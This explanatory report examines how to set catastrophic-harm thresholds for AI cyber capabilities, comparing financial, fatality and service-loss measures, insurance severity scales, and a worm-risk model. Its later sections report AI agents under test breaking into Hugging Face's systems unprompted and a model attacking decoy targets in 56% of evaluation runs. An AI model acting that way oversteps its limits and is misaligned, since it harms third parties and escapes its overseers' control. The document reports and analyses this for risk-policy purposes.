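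Descriptions of lost services can also be too vague to act on. In 2021 the US Congress created a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help victims of significant incidents. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) reports that the government has never used the fund, partly because officials must first judge whether "otherwise available resources" would be enough. Leiserson recommends that a body like the Cyber Monitoring Centre rate American incidents, so that its ratings could release the money. Officials would find an outside rating easier to apply than a judgement about need. But the Centre bases its ratings mostly on financial loss, so the proposal would bring back the problems that defining catastrophe by lost services was meant to solve.

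Some harms fit none of the three measures. An attack that altered the voter rolls before a close election, for example, might cost little, stop no service for long and kill nobody. Nayak and colleagues sort harm to civilians into five categories: infrastructure, finance, healthcare, supply chains and democratic processes. They give each type of attack a severity score in each category, but the scores are illustrative and not based on data, so a developer can't use them to set a harm level.

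### Deaths, and what they imply about money

Chin and Posner both take their scale from events that kill far more people than any cyberattack has. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths. That is at least 1,000 times the lowest reading of OpenAI's level and 40,000 times California's. Chin adds that people don't usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic. By that standard, none of the attacks in the table comes close to being a useful anchor.

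People who object to defining catastrophe by deaths usually concede that deaths matter most, but they object because very few have a proven link to a cyberattack. Nuclear regulators set limits on the risk of death without waiting for a record of accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the British rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers estimate the risk by working out how often each part of a plant fails and what happens when it does.

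Cyber risk lacks models that good because attackers, unlike failing pumps, choose the worst moment to strike. A developer's estimate of the deaths from a hospital attack would be rough, though perhaps no rougher than the $7.3 billion estimate of NotPetya's indirect losses.

A definition of catastrophe that sets thresholds in both deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them, even if its writers didn't intend one. The rate is the money threshold divided by the number of deaths.

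| Level | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, final law | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York, before its amendment | 100 killed or seriously hurt | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, lowest reading | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| UK National Risk Register, "moderate" | 200 killed | £200 million to £900 million | £1 million to £4.5 million |

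The British figures come from the government's list of the worst emergencies it plans for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the July 2026 edition rates several possible cyberattacks "moderate," meaning up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. These are the upper ends of ranges, so the division is only a rough guide.

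Governments already put a value on preventing a death when they decide, for example, whether to pay for a safer road. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. British officials use roughly £2 million.

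California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion imply a value of $20 million per death, about one and a half times the $13.7 million that federal road planners use. At the federal value, it would take 73 deaths to match $1 billion. OpenAI's thresholds imply about seven times the federal value, but that figure is uncertain because "thousands" of deaths could mean 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars could mean $900 billion. The implied value could be anywhere from $22 million to $450 million per death, all of which is above the federal value. The British register's range, by contrast, includes the official British value.

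The gap is wider for injuries. The Department of Transportation values a "serious" injury at about a tenth of a death, though its medical definition of "serious" may not match California's. By that measure, an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would do about $73 million of harm. It would still reach California's threshold, while an attack that destroyed $900 million of property would not.

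This mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. Lawmakers might think that an attack that hurts 51 people shows that cyberattacks can cause physical harm, and that the next one could be much worse. Or they might reject trading lives for dollars at any fixed rate. Koessler and colleagues point out that every way of limiting risk reflects an ethical view, usually an unstated one. Limits on likelihood and severity lean towards adding up welfare, but regulators can build in other values. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A harm level for AI could likewise set a lower number of deaths for attacks on hospitals.

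### Scales that combine measures

Four scales rate the severity of cyber incidents or scenarios by more than one measure. One is the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the White House published in 2016.

| Scale | What raises the rating | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monitoring Centre, 0 to 5 | Money lost and number of organisations affected | More than £5 billion and more than 136,000 organisations |
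| NCSC and UK police, 6 to 1 | Essential services, national security, the economy, the size of the victim | Sustained disruption or a threat to national security, with severe consequences or deaths |
| US severity schema, 0 to 5 | Likely effect on health, safety, security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties | An imminent threat to infrastructure services, the government's stability or lives |
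| UK National Risk Register | Deaths, casualties and cost of a possible event, alongside its likelihood | "Catastrophic" |

The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale is the easiest to check because the Centre publishes its reasoning. Insurers wanted the scale because they can price everyday cybercrime but struggle with events that hit many customers at once. A hurricane-style rating would let them specify in a policy which events they cover. According to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, ratings start at £100 million, and an organisation counts as affected if it lost at least £1,000. A committee of experts makes the final decision.

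The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated the Jaguar Land Rover attack Category 3, which requires a loss of £1 billion to £5 billion and more than 2,700 affected organisations. It estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It counted only losses in Britain.

The calculation starts from lost production of about 5,000 vehicles a week, at £108 million a week in lost profit and fixed costs. That is £21,600 a vehicle, well below the selling price. NotPetya's victims often reported lost sales in full, so a direct comparison would understate the cost of the British attack relative to NotPetya.

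The Centre also assumed a steady recovery from 8 October to early January. That adds about 12 and a half weeks at an average of half the weekly loss, or roughly £675 million, to the £540 million for the five-week stoppage. The factories therefore account for about £1.2 billion of the total, before subtracting a small allowance for extra production later. Suppliers and dealers make up most of the rest.

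The restart went faster than that. Jaguar Land Rover said production was back to normal by mid-November, according to The Independent's *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact*. On the Centre's own weekly figure, the earlier recovery would cut the factories' loss by about £380 million and bring the total to around £1.5 billion, just below the bottom of the Centre's range. Suppliers' losses would fall too. But the estimate would have to drop by nearly half before the attack left Category 3. Broad categories are useful because an error that would move an attack across a single fixed line, such as $1 billion, can leave its category unchanged.

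Company accounts also make it hard to isolate the cost of a cyberattack. Jaguar Land Rover lost £310 million before tax in the last quarter of 2025, after a profit of £523 million a year earlier. It blamed the attack, US tariffs, the end of old Jaguar models and a weak market in China, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the £833 million swing each caused.

The smaller case is the spring 2025 attacks on Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, another retailer, which the Centre treated as one event and rated Category 2. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (2026) gives an estimated loss of £270 million to £440 million, with a middle figure of £355 million (about $473 million). Marks and Spencer alone lost around £300 million and its online services were down for two months, according to a news agency report in Sakshi Post's *Cyberattack on Jaguar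 Land Rover costs UK economy $2.55 billion*. That leaves only about £55 million of the middle figure for the Co-op and everyone else, so the two numbers probably count different things. Even the top of the range is well under California's level.

A scale built on money also ranks attacks on health services low. Computer Weekly reports that in trial ratings of three past events, the Centre's experts put the CrowdStrike outage in Category 3, above the attack on Synnovis, the blood-testing company whose delays contributed to a patient's death in London. The Centre's report on Jaguar Land Rover describes suppliers cutting pay and laying off staff, and says the attack did not endanger lives as some attacks on healthcare had, but these human effects do not change the rating.

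NCSC's scale would treat the attack on the carmaker differently, because a serious impact on the British economy fits Category 2, the second-highest. The attacker's identity could also affect the category, although the £1.9 billion loss would be the same. A loose group of criminals first claimed the attack, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now believe Russians were behind it. If a state was responsible, the attack might affect national security, which is part of NCSC's definition of Category 1.

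The national scales cover more kinds of harm. The US schema, for example, includes harm to foreign relations, so it would cover an attack like Stuxnet. To do this, the scales rely on words such as "serious" and "severe," which two officials could apply differently to the same attack. Such disagreement matters little when the rating only decides who leads the response, but it would matter more if a model's release depended on the rating.

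The register's labels also show how much the meaning of "catastrophic" depends on the other risks listed. The government rates an attack that wrecks a water company's control systems and disrupts supply for months as "moderate," the same as the data centre attack. That rating covers up to 200 deaths, four times California's casualty figure. British planners compare cyberattacks with pandemics and wars, a comparison Californian lawmakers did not have to make.

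### Harm that happened and harm that could have

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has kept access to American critical infrastructure for at least five years, according to Nayak and colleagues. It has caused almost no measurable damage, so it would score close to zero on money, services and deaths. But Ciaran Martin, the founder of the NCSC and a member of the Centre's technical committee, said that Volt Typhoon, "if realised, is a Category 5."

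Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026) describes such an attack as costing over £5 billion and affecting tens of thousands of organisations. That would meet the top category's financial threshold but not its threshold of 136,000 organisations, unless "tens of thousands" is an understatement.

The NCSC can rate an attack higher because of the harm it might cause. An attack that has a serious impact on a medium-sized organisation is Category 4, and so is one that poses "a considerable risk" to a large one. This suits people who must respond during an attack, because they are trying to prevent the damage.

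Judging past attacks by what they could have done suits an AI threshold less well, because a risk threshold keeps the size of a harm separate from its likelihood. A company that sets the size by what Volt Typhoon could do, or by a worst-case version of WannaCry, should also estimate how likely that outcome is. Treating an attack as catastrophic because it might have been, and then adding a probability, counts the danger twice. The risk register puts the likelihood of the water attack at 5% to 25% and rates its impact separately.

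California's definition also separates the size of the harm from its likelihood. It gives the size in numbers but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material," which leaves the developer to judge the likelihood.

### One event or many

Insurers have good reason to care about single events. *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, by Alex Mican of Moody's, which sells models of cyber risk, describes most attacks on individual companies as "attritional," meaning frequent and fairly small. Insurers can pay for these out of ordinary earnings. Systemic attacks, which spread through shared networks and software to thousands of organisations, are rare but could exhaust an insurer's capital.

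The same reasoning applies outside insurance. Hospitals can take in a neighbour's patients, but not if hackers disable all the hospitals in a region at once, so the harm grows faster than the number of hospitals disabled. California's single-incident rule makes sense on this view, because a given loss is usually easier to bear when it is spread over many months and places.

Judging each attack separately makes less sense for a company deciding whether to release a model than for an insurer. Koessler and colleagues note that AI risk could come largely from a small number of decisions, such as whether to train or deploy a system. If one release led to six attacks the size of the one on British retailers, the losses would total about £2.1 billion, more than Jaguar Land Rover's. Yet each attack would be a Category 2 event, and none would reach California's threshold.

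Counting the total harm from a model's release is difficult because criminals already attack companies every day without help from AI. The developer would have to estimate how much harm its model added to a large and changing background. A single enormous attack would stand out, but a developer acting in good faith could miss a 10% rise in ransomware. A workable policy therefore probably needs a threshold for a single event, which outsiders can check, and a separate limit on total added harm, which the developer would have to estimate before release.

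### Joining the measures with "or"

California, New York, Illinois and OpenAI all define catastrophe by harm to people or financial damage, so an event needs to reach only one of the two thresholds. This includes some events that a single measure would miss. A hospital attack that killed 60 people and cost $20 million would count, and so would a worm that destroyed $3 billion of data and hurt nobody.

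On the Cyber Monitoring Centre's grid, by contrast, Category 3 requires both a large loss and many victims, because the Centre is looking for events that spread through the economy. An attack that destroyed £4 billion of equipment at one firm with few suppliers would fail the test for number of organisations affected. Requiring both conditions is sensible for finding systemic events but works poorly for identifying catastrophes, because a harm can be catastrophic by one measure alone.

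Joining the two thresholds with "or" also leaves a gap. An attack on a chemical plant that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would reach neither of California's figures, though most people would think it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody. Valuing the 40 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's rate adds about $550 million, for a total of about $1.45 billion.

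A lawmaker could close the gap by adding the two parts together:

(people killed or seriously injured ÷ 50) + (property damage ÷ $1 billion) ≥ 1

The chemical plant scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so it counts as catastrophic. The formula keeps both of California's existing figures, because 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would score 1 alone. It would also include smaller events, such as an attack that injured 25 people and did $500 million of damage, so a lawmaker would have to raise both figures to keep the total number of events the same.

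Lost services could be a third term, measured for example as person-days without power, heat, water or fuel, divided by one million. The 2015 power cut would add 0.14 and the Lviv attack 0.15. Neither would be catastrophic by itself, but either would count if deaths and damage raised the total to the threshold. The measure would still need a rule for fuel, because nobody knows how many people went without it.

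The formula makes explicit how deaths, lost services and money are weighed against one another, so somebody has to defend the weights. Under the present wording, a company or a legislature can value a life at $20 million or $100 million without saying so. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and they suggest public consultation, which the US nuclear regulator used when it set its safety goals.

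## From a level of harm to a capability that can be tested

A developer that has chosen a level of harm must then work out which capability would let someone cause it. A past attack can help, because investigators usually know roughly what the attackers needed. But WannaCry, the Ukrainian power cuts and the Colonial Pipeline attack had very different requirements, so the attack a developer chooses largely determines what it tests. Halstead and Righetti give the fullest public example, working from the 2017 worms to a specific test result.

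### What the 2017 worms depended on

Building WannaCry or NotPetya meant finding a flaw in Windows, writing an exploit for it, and writing the rest of the worm, including the payload. Halstead and Righetti argue that the exploit was much harder than the rest. Analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit both worms used. That would have cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000, depending on whether one person or five worked on it. Criminals now sell payloads like those in the two worms for about $1,000.

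The dates support this, since WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared within 11 weeks of the EternalBlue leak in April 2017 and are the only major worms in the data since 2009. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but carried no destructive payload, and its developer abandoned it after it attracted press attention.

Many independent hackers could now download EternalBlue, yet governments made both WannaCry and NotPetya, which suggests that the exploit wasn't the only obstacle. Even North Korea's hackers made numerous mistakes in WannaCry's code. Halstead and Righetti accept that building a worm from the exploit takes real skill. But Microsoft had already issued a fix, so independent hackers had only about three months before most computers had it, which is too short a time to prove that they couldn't build a worm.

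The definition of an elite exploit is based on the features that made EternalBlue useful. A worm that needs nobody to click on anything can spread faster than warnings do, and a high degree of control lets it destroy backups as well as files. The minimum reach of 10 million systems is less closely tied to harm. To match NotPetya's 664,000 infections, a worm that worked on only 10 million computers would have to infect one in 15 of them. WannaCry infected about one in 1,700 of the 400 million computers that were vulnerable before Microsoft's fix. An exploit could therefore count as elite and still do far less than $1 billion of damage.

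### A quarter of moderately skilled hackers

The trigger is a hypothetical study in which access to an AI model lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers find flaws and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. A moderately skilled hacker here means a professional working alone, with several weeks and up to $10,000 to spend on an operation. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, without better AI, such a person has about a 0.1% chance of writing an elite exploit in a year.

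They focus on these hackers because the most capable governments can almost certainly write elite exploits already, so a model would add little. Individuals also have a record of releasing worms when they can, and the makers of about a quarter of the 17 major worms from 1998 to 2017 may have wanted to cause widespread destruction.

They chose 25% as a condition to ask about, and they don't claim that the danger starts there. Their survey respondents put the number of moderately skilled hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and even 5% would be 500 to 5,000. If one person is enough to release a worm, the risk at 5% could be much more than a fifth of the risk at 25%.

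To turn the trigger into money, they divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it can build a major worm by the chance that at least one member is willing to release it. The result is p, the yearly chance of an attack from that class. They then combine the classes:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

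For example, if two classes had chances of 10% and 5% and the others had none, the combined chance would be 14.5%. With a worm that costs $10 billion, the expected damage would be $1.45 billion a year. The harm that the AI model adds is the difference between the expected damage with the model and without it.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of hackers, which is a weakness. Suppose 2% of moderately skilled hackers could build a worm. If only one wanted to, the chance of an attack would be 2%, but if 100 wanted to, the chance that at least one of them could would be 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, the model should probably have included the number of people in each class as a separate variable.

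The study would also cost about $1.2 million, because 20 hackers working for three months is five years of labour at the US government hacker's salary used elsewhere, plus overheads. If five of the 20 succeeded, the measured success rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. A company would also have to wait three months for the result. In practice, developers mostly test the model on its own and infer how much it would help people.

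### What the experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included eight experts and 13 superforecasters. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, included four experts and 13 superforecasters.

The first wave asked how the danger in 2026 would change if models met the trigger and anyone could download them without safeguards.

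| Median answer | Without better AI | If models met the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: the same | About 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The two starting percentages are calculated backwards from the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times. The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold according to the published summary.

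Survey respondents' estimates of annual damage without better AI are hard to believe. They are at least ten times the roughly $1 billion a year implied by the two worms since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. The proportional increase respondents expected from better AI may be more useful. If $1 billion a year rose three- to fivefold, the AI model would add $2 billion to $4 billion, which is within the $1 billion to $10 billion range from Halstead and Righetti's own risk model. This is only weak confirmation, because they adjusted some of the risk model's inputs to match the survey.

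The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. Respondents disagreed about how willing governments would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level groups were. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than its size.

The answers also depend on how the developer releases its model. The median respondent expected less risk if the developer kept the model on its own servers and trained it to refuse such requests, or gave selected defenders a four-month head start. But respondents disagreed about how much either policy would help, and some doubted that four months was enough to find and fix everything.

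Models have since improved faster than the respondents expected. In the report's summary, the median expert expected the trigger to be met in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though a later passage gives 2032 and 2030. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti write that they "now appear conservative." Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, while Mythos wrote 181.

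Those results come from Anthropic's own expert teams, which had large computing budgets. No single exploit they demonstrated met the full definition of elite. One came close, but the operating system it worked on had too few users. The trigger also hasn't formally been met, because Anthropic hasn't released Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version would meet the trigger.

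### How long to keep counting the harm

A developer's estimate also depends on how many months of damage it includes. In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti recommend counting expected costs for about 6 to 12 months after release. Models that anyone can download seem to lag the best ones by about six months, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Once a comparable downloadable model is available, attackers could switch to it regardless of what the first developer had done.

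They also point out that laws often apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, and developers need less of it every year to reach the same performance. Better methods cut the amount needed two- to sixfold a year. A year later, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.7 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold in California's law.

Defenders' habits suggest a similar period. Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to rise for two weeks to three months after a release, while attackers use new exploits against people who haven't installed the fixes. Software makers can also use AI to remove flaws before selling a product, but that protection may take 6 to 12 months to arrive, as new versions replace old ones.

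If a model adds $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year, a six-month window would count $500 million to $5 billion. A window that short makes sense for a company asking what its own release changes. It makes less sense if the release helps competitors catch up sooner, because the company would then be partly responsible for the later harm. A lawmaker who can restrain every developer at once also has less reason to stop counting harm after a year.

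### Tests based on the other attacks

The other attacks would lead a developer to different tests:

| Past attack | What the attackers needed most | What a developer might test |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and NotPetya | An exploit that worked on millions of computers | Whether a model helps hackers write one |
| Ukraine's power grid | Months of access and knowledge of the control systems | Whether a model can run a long operation inside a simulated utility |
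| Stuxnet | Detailed knowledge of one plant, and centrifuges to practise on | Whether a model knows that equipment, though it can't supply the machines |
| Colonial Pipeline | One employee's password, and ransomware | How many ordinary attacks a model lets one criminal run, and at what cost |

Stuxnet shows that a test can measure a difficult skill and still miss most of what made an attack difficult. Estimates of the cost of its software range from $3 million to $20 million, while the whole operation may have cost $1 billion or more. If a model had written all the code for free, the attackers would have saved at most about 2%. Most of the money presumably went on spying, mock centrifuges and testing, which exploit benchmarks don't cover.

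The Colonial attackers needed almost no advanced skill. If a developer set its threshold at "can do what the Colonial attackers did", models that are already widely available would probably meet it, as would plenty of people without any model. A more useful test would measure whether AI makes such attacks cheaper or more frequent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026) examines AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It models cyber risk as a network of linked probabilities and uses test results to inform the individual links. This approach suits ordinary attacks better than testing for one rare skill.

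The severity of an attack is therefore separate from how difficult it was to carry out. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, infected about 50 million computers, and one study estimates that it took one person two weeks of work. WannaCry infected about 230,000, and building it and its exploit probably took at least a year of skilled work. ILOVEYOU spread further with much less work because difficulty depends on the defences of the time, and email filters and automatic updates were rare in 2000. The severity of an attack depends largely on which systems fail and who relies on them.

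A severe past attack points to a dangerous capability only if the attackers were short of something that a model can supply, and if other people would use it. The 2017 worms plausibly meet both conditions. A model could supply only a small part of what the Stuxnet attackers needed. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated £1.9 billion of damage, but it isn't clear from that figure whether the attackers lacked anything that AI could have provided.

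### Astra's rating and the Hugging Face break-in

Two events in the summer of 2026 gave developers newer evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 1 September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, the first model it had placed there. Astra took no part in the break-in, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the two events as separate developments.

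OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

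Neither of those last two results is an elite exploit as Halstead and Righetti define it, because the first requires someone to open a file and the second requires prior access to the computer. OpenAI's rating concerns what a model can do by itself, while the 25% trigger concerns how many people succeed with its help. Astra could therefore be Critical without meeting the trigger, which a model that isn't Critical could meet by being a very good tutor.

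OpenAI's announcement gives no estimate of how much damage Astra could do. Even the costliest worm that Halstead and Righetti consider feasible today would fall short of the company's level for severe harm. If they are right, OpenAI must have based the rating on other kinds of attack, several attacks together or a higher estimate of the damage, but outsiders can't tell which.

The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were not rated Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. It also reports that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI's September account does not quantify the damage at Hugging Face. Most of the consequences it describes are OpenAI's own precautions, such as pausing some training for two weeks and delaying a large training run until 28 August. The main disruption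 at Colonial also came from the company stopping its own work.

The model with the higher rating had caused no recorded harm, while models with lower ratings had carried out a real intrusion. The rating could still be right, because it describes what could happen and OpenAI had added safeguards. But a company can't infer what its models will do from how well they write exploits. Access to outside systems and weak monitoring also mattered. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this.

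The break-in probably meets the condition on human oversight in California's definition, because the agents acted without a person directing them, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests $1 billion of damage. NotPetya, by contrast, was a costly attack that people directed.

The break-in was more useful as a scenario than as a measure of harm. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been working on and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Halstead and Righetti had to guess how willing human attackers would be, but a developer can measure how often a model attempts an attack nobody asked for. Still, Astra's result applies only to those test conditions, and a model may behave differently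 in a situation its developer hasn't thought of.

### Attacks by many agents at once

In 2017, skilled people were scarce, and an attacker could get around that only with a self-copying worm. Every copy used the same few methods, so Microsoft's fix and one kill switch could do much to contain WannaCry. AI agents might not have that weakness. Scientific American describes an AI-powered worm that researchers built in an isolated virtual environment. Unlike earlier worms, which could only follow their designers' instructions, this one can learn and doesn't depend on a single flaw.

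A fix ends an outbreak only if enough computers have it. If each infected computer would otherwise infect three others, a worm that uses one flaw dies out when 80% of computers have the fix. If a worm can use any of three flaws, a computer is safe only when it has all three fixes. If 80% of computers have each fix, independently of the others, only 51% have all three, so each infected computer infects about 1.5 others and the outbreak grows. In practice, organisations that install one fix usually install the rest, so the share with all three would be between 51% and 80%.

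Halstead and Righetti leave worms that rewrite themselves after release out of their model. They warn that these worms may need different thresholds, which AI models could reach before they can write elite exploits. A developer that relied only on the 2017 attacks might therefore test for the wrong ability, or set a threshold that takes effect too late.

Running many agents also creates problems that WannaCry's makers didn't face. Copying a worm is almost free, but each agent needs computing power to plan and act. An AI company can shut down agents running on its servers if it notices them, but noticing took OpenAI a week in July. An attacker using a freely downloadable model would avoid that risk but would have to pay for computers or hijack them. Thousands of agents searching for targets would also create unusual traffic, which modern security software looks for.

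Agents could also do great damage without a worm, by running many ordinary attacks at the same time. The ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro cost $67 million to $84 million, so 12 to 15 attacks of that size would cost $1 billion. Until now, a criminal group would have needed enough skilled people to run them all at once. The Norsk Hydro attack is a reasonable guide to the damage at each company, but not to how many companies one person with a thousand agents could attack in a week. A developer would have to measure that directly, by testing how many simulated companies a model can break into at once and how much human help it needs.
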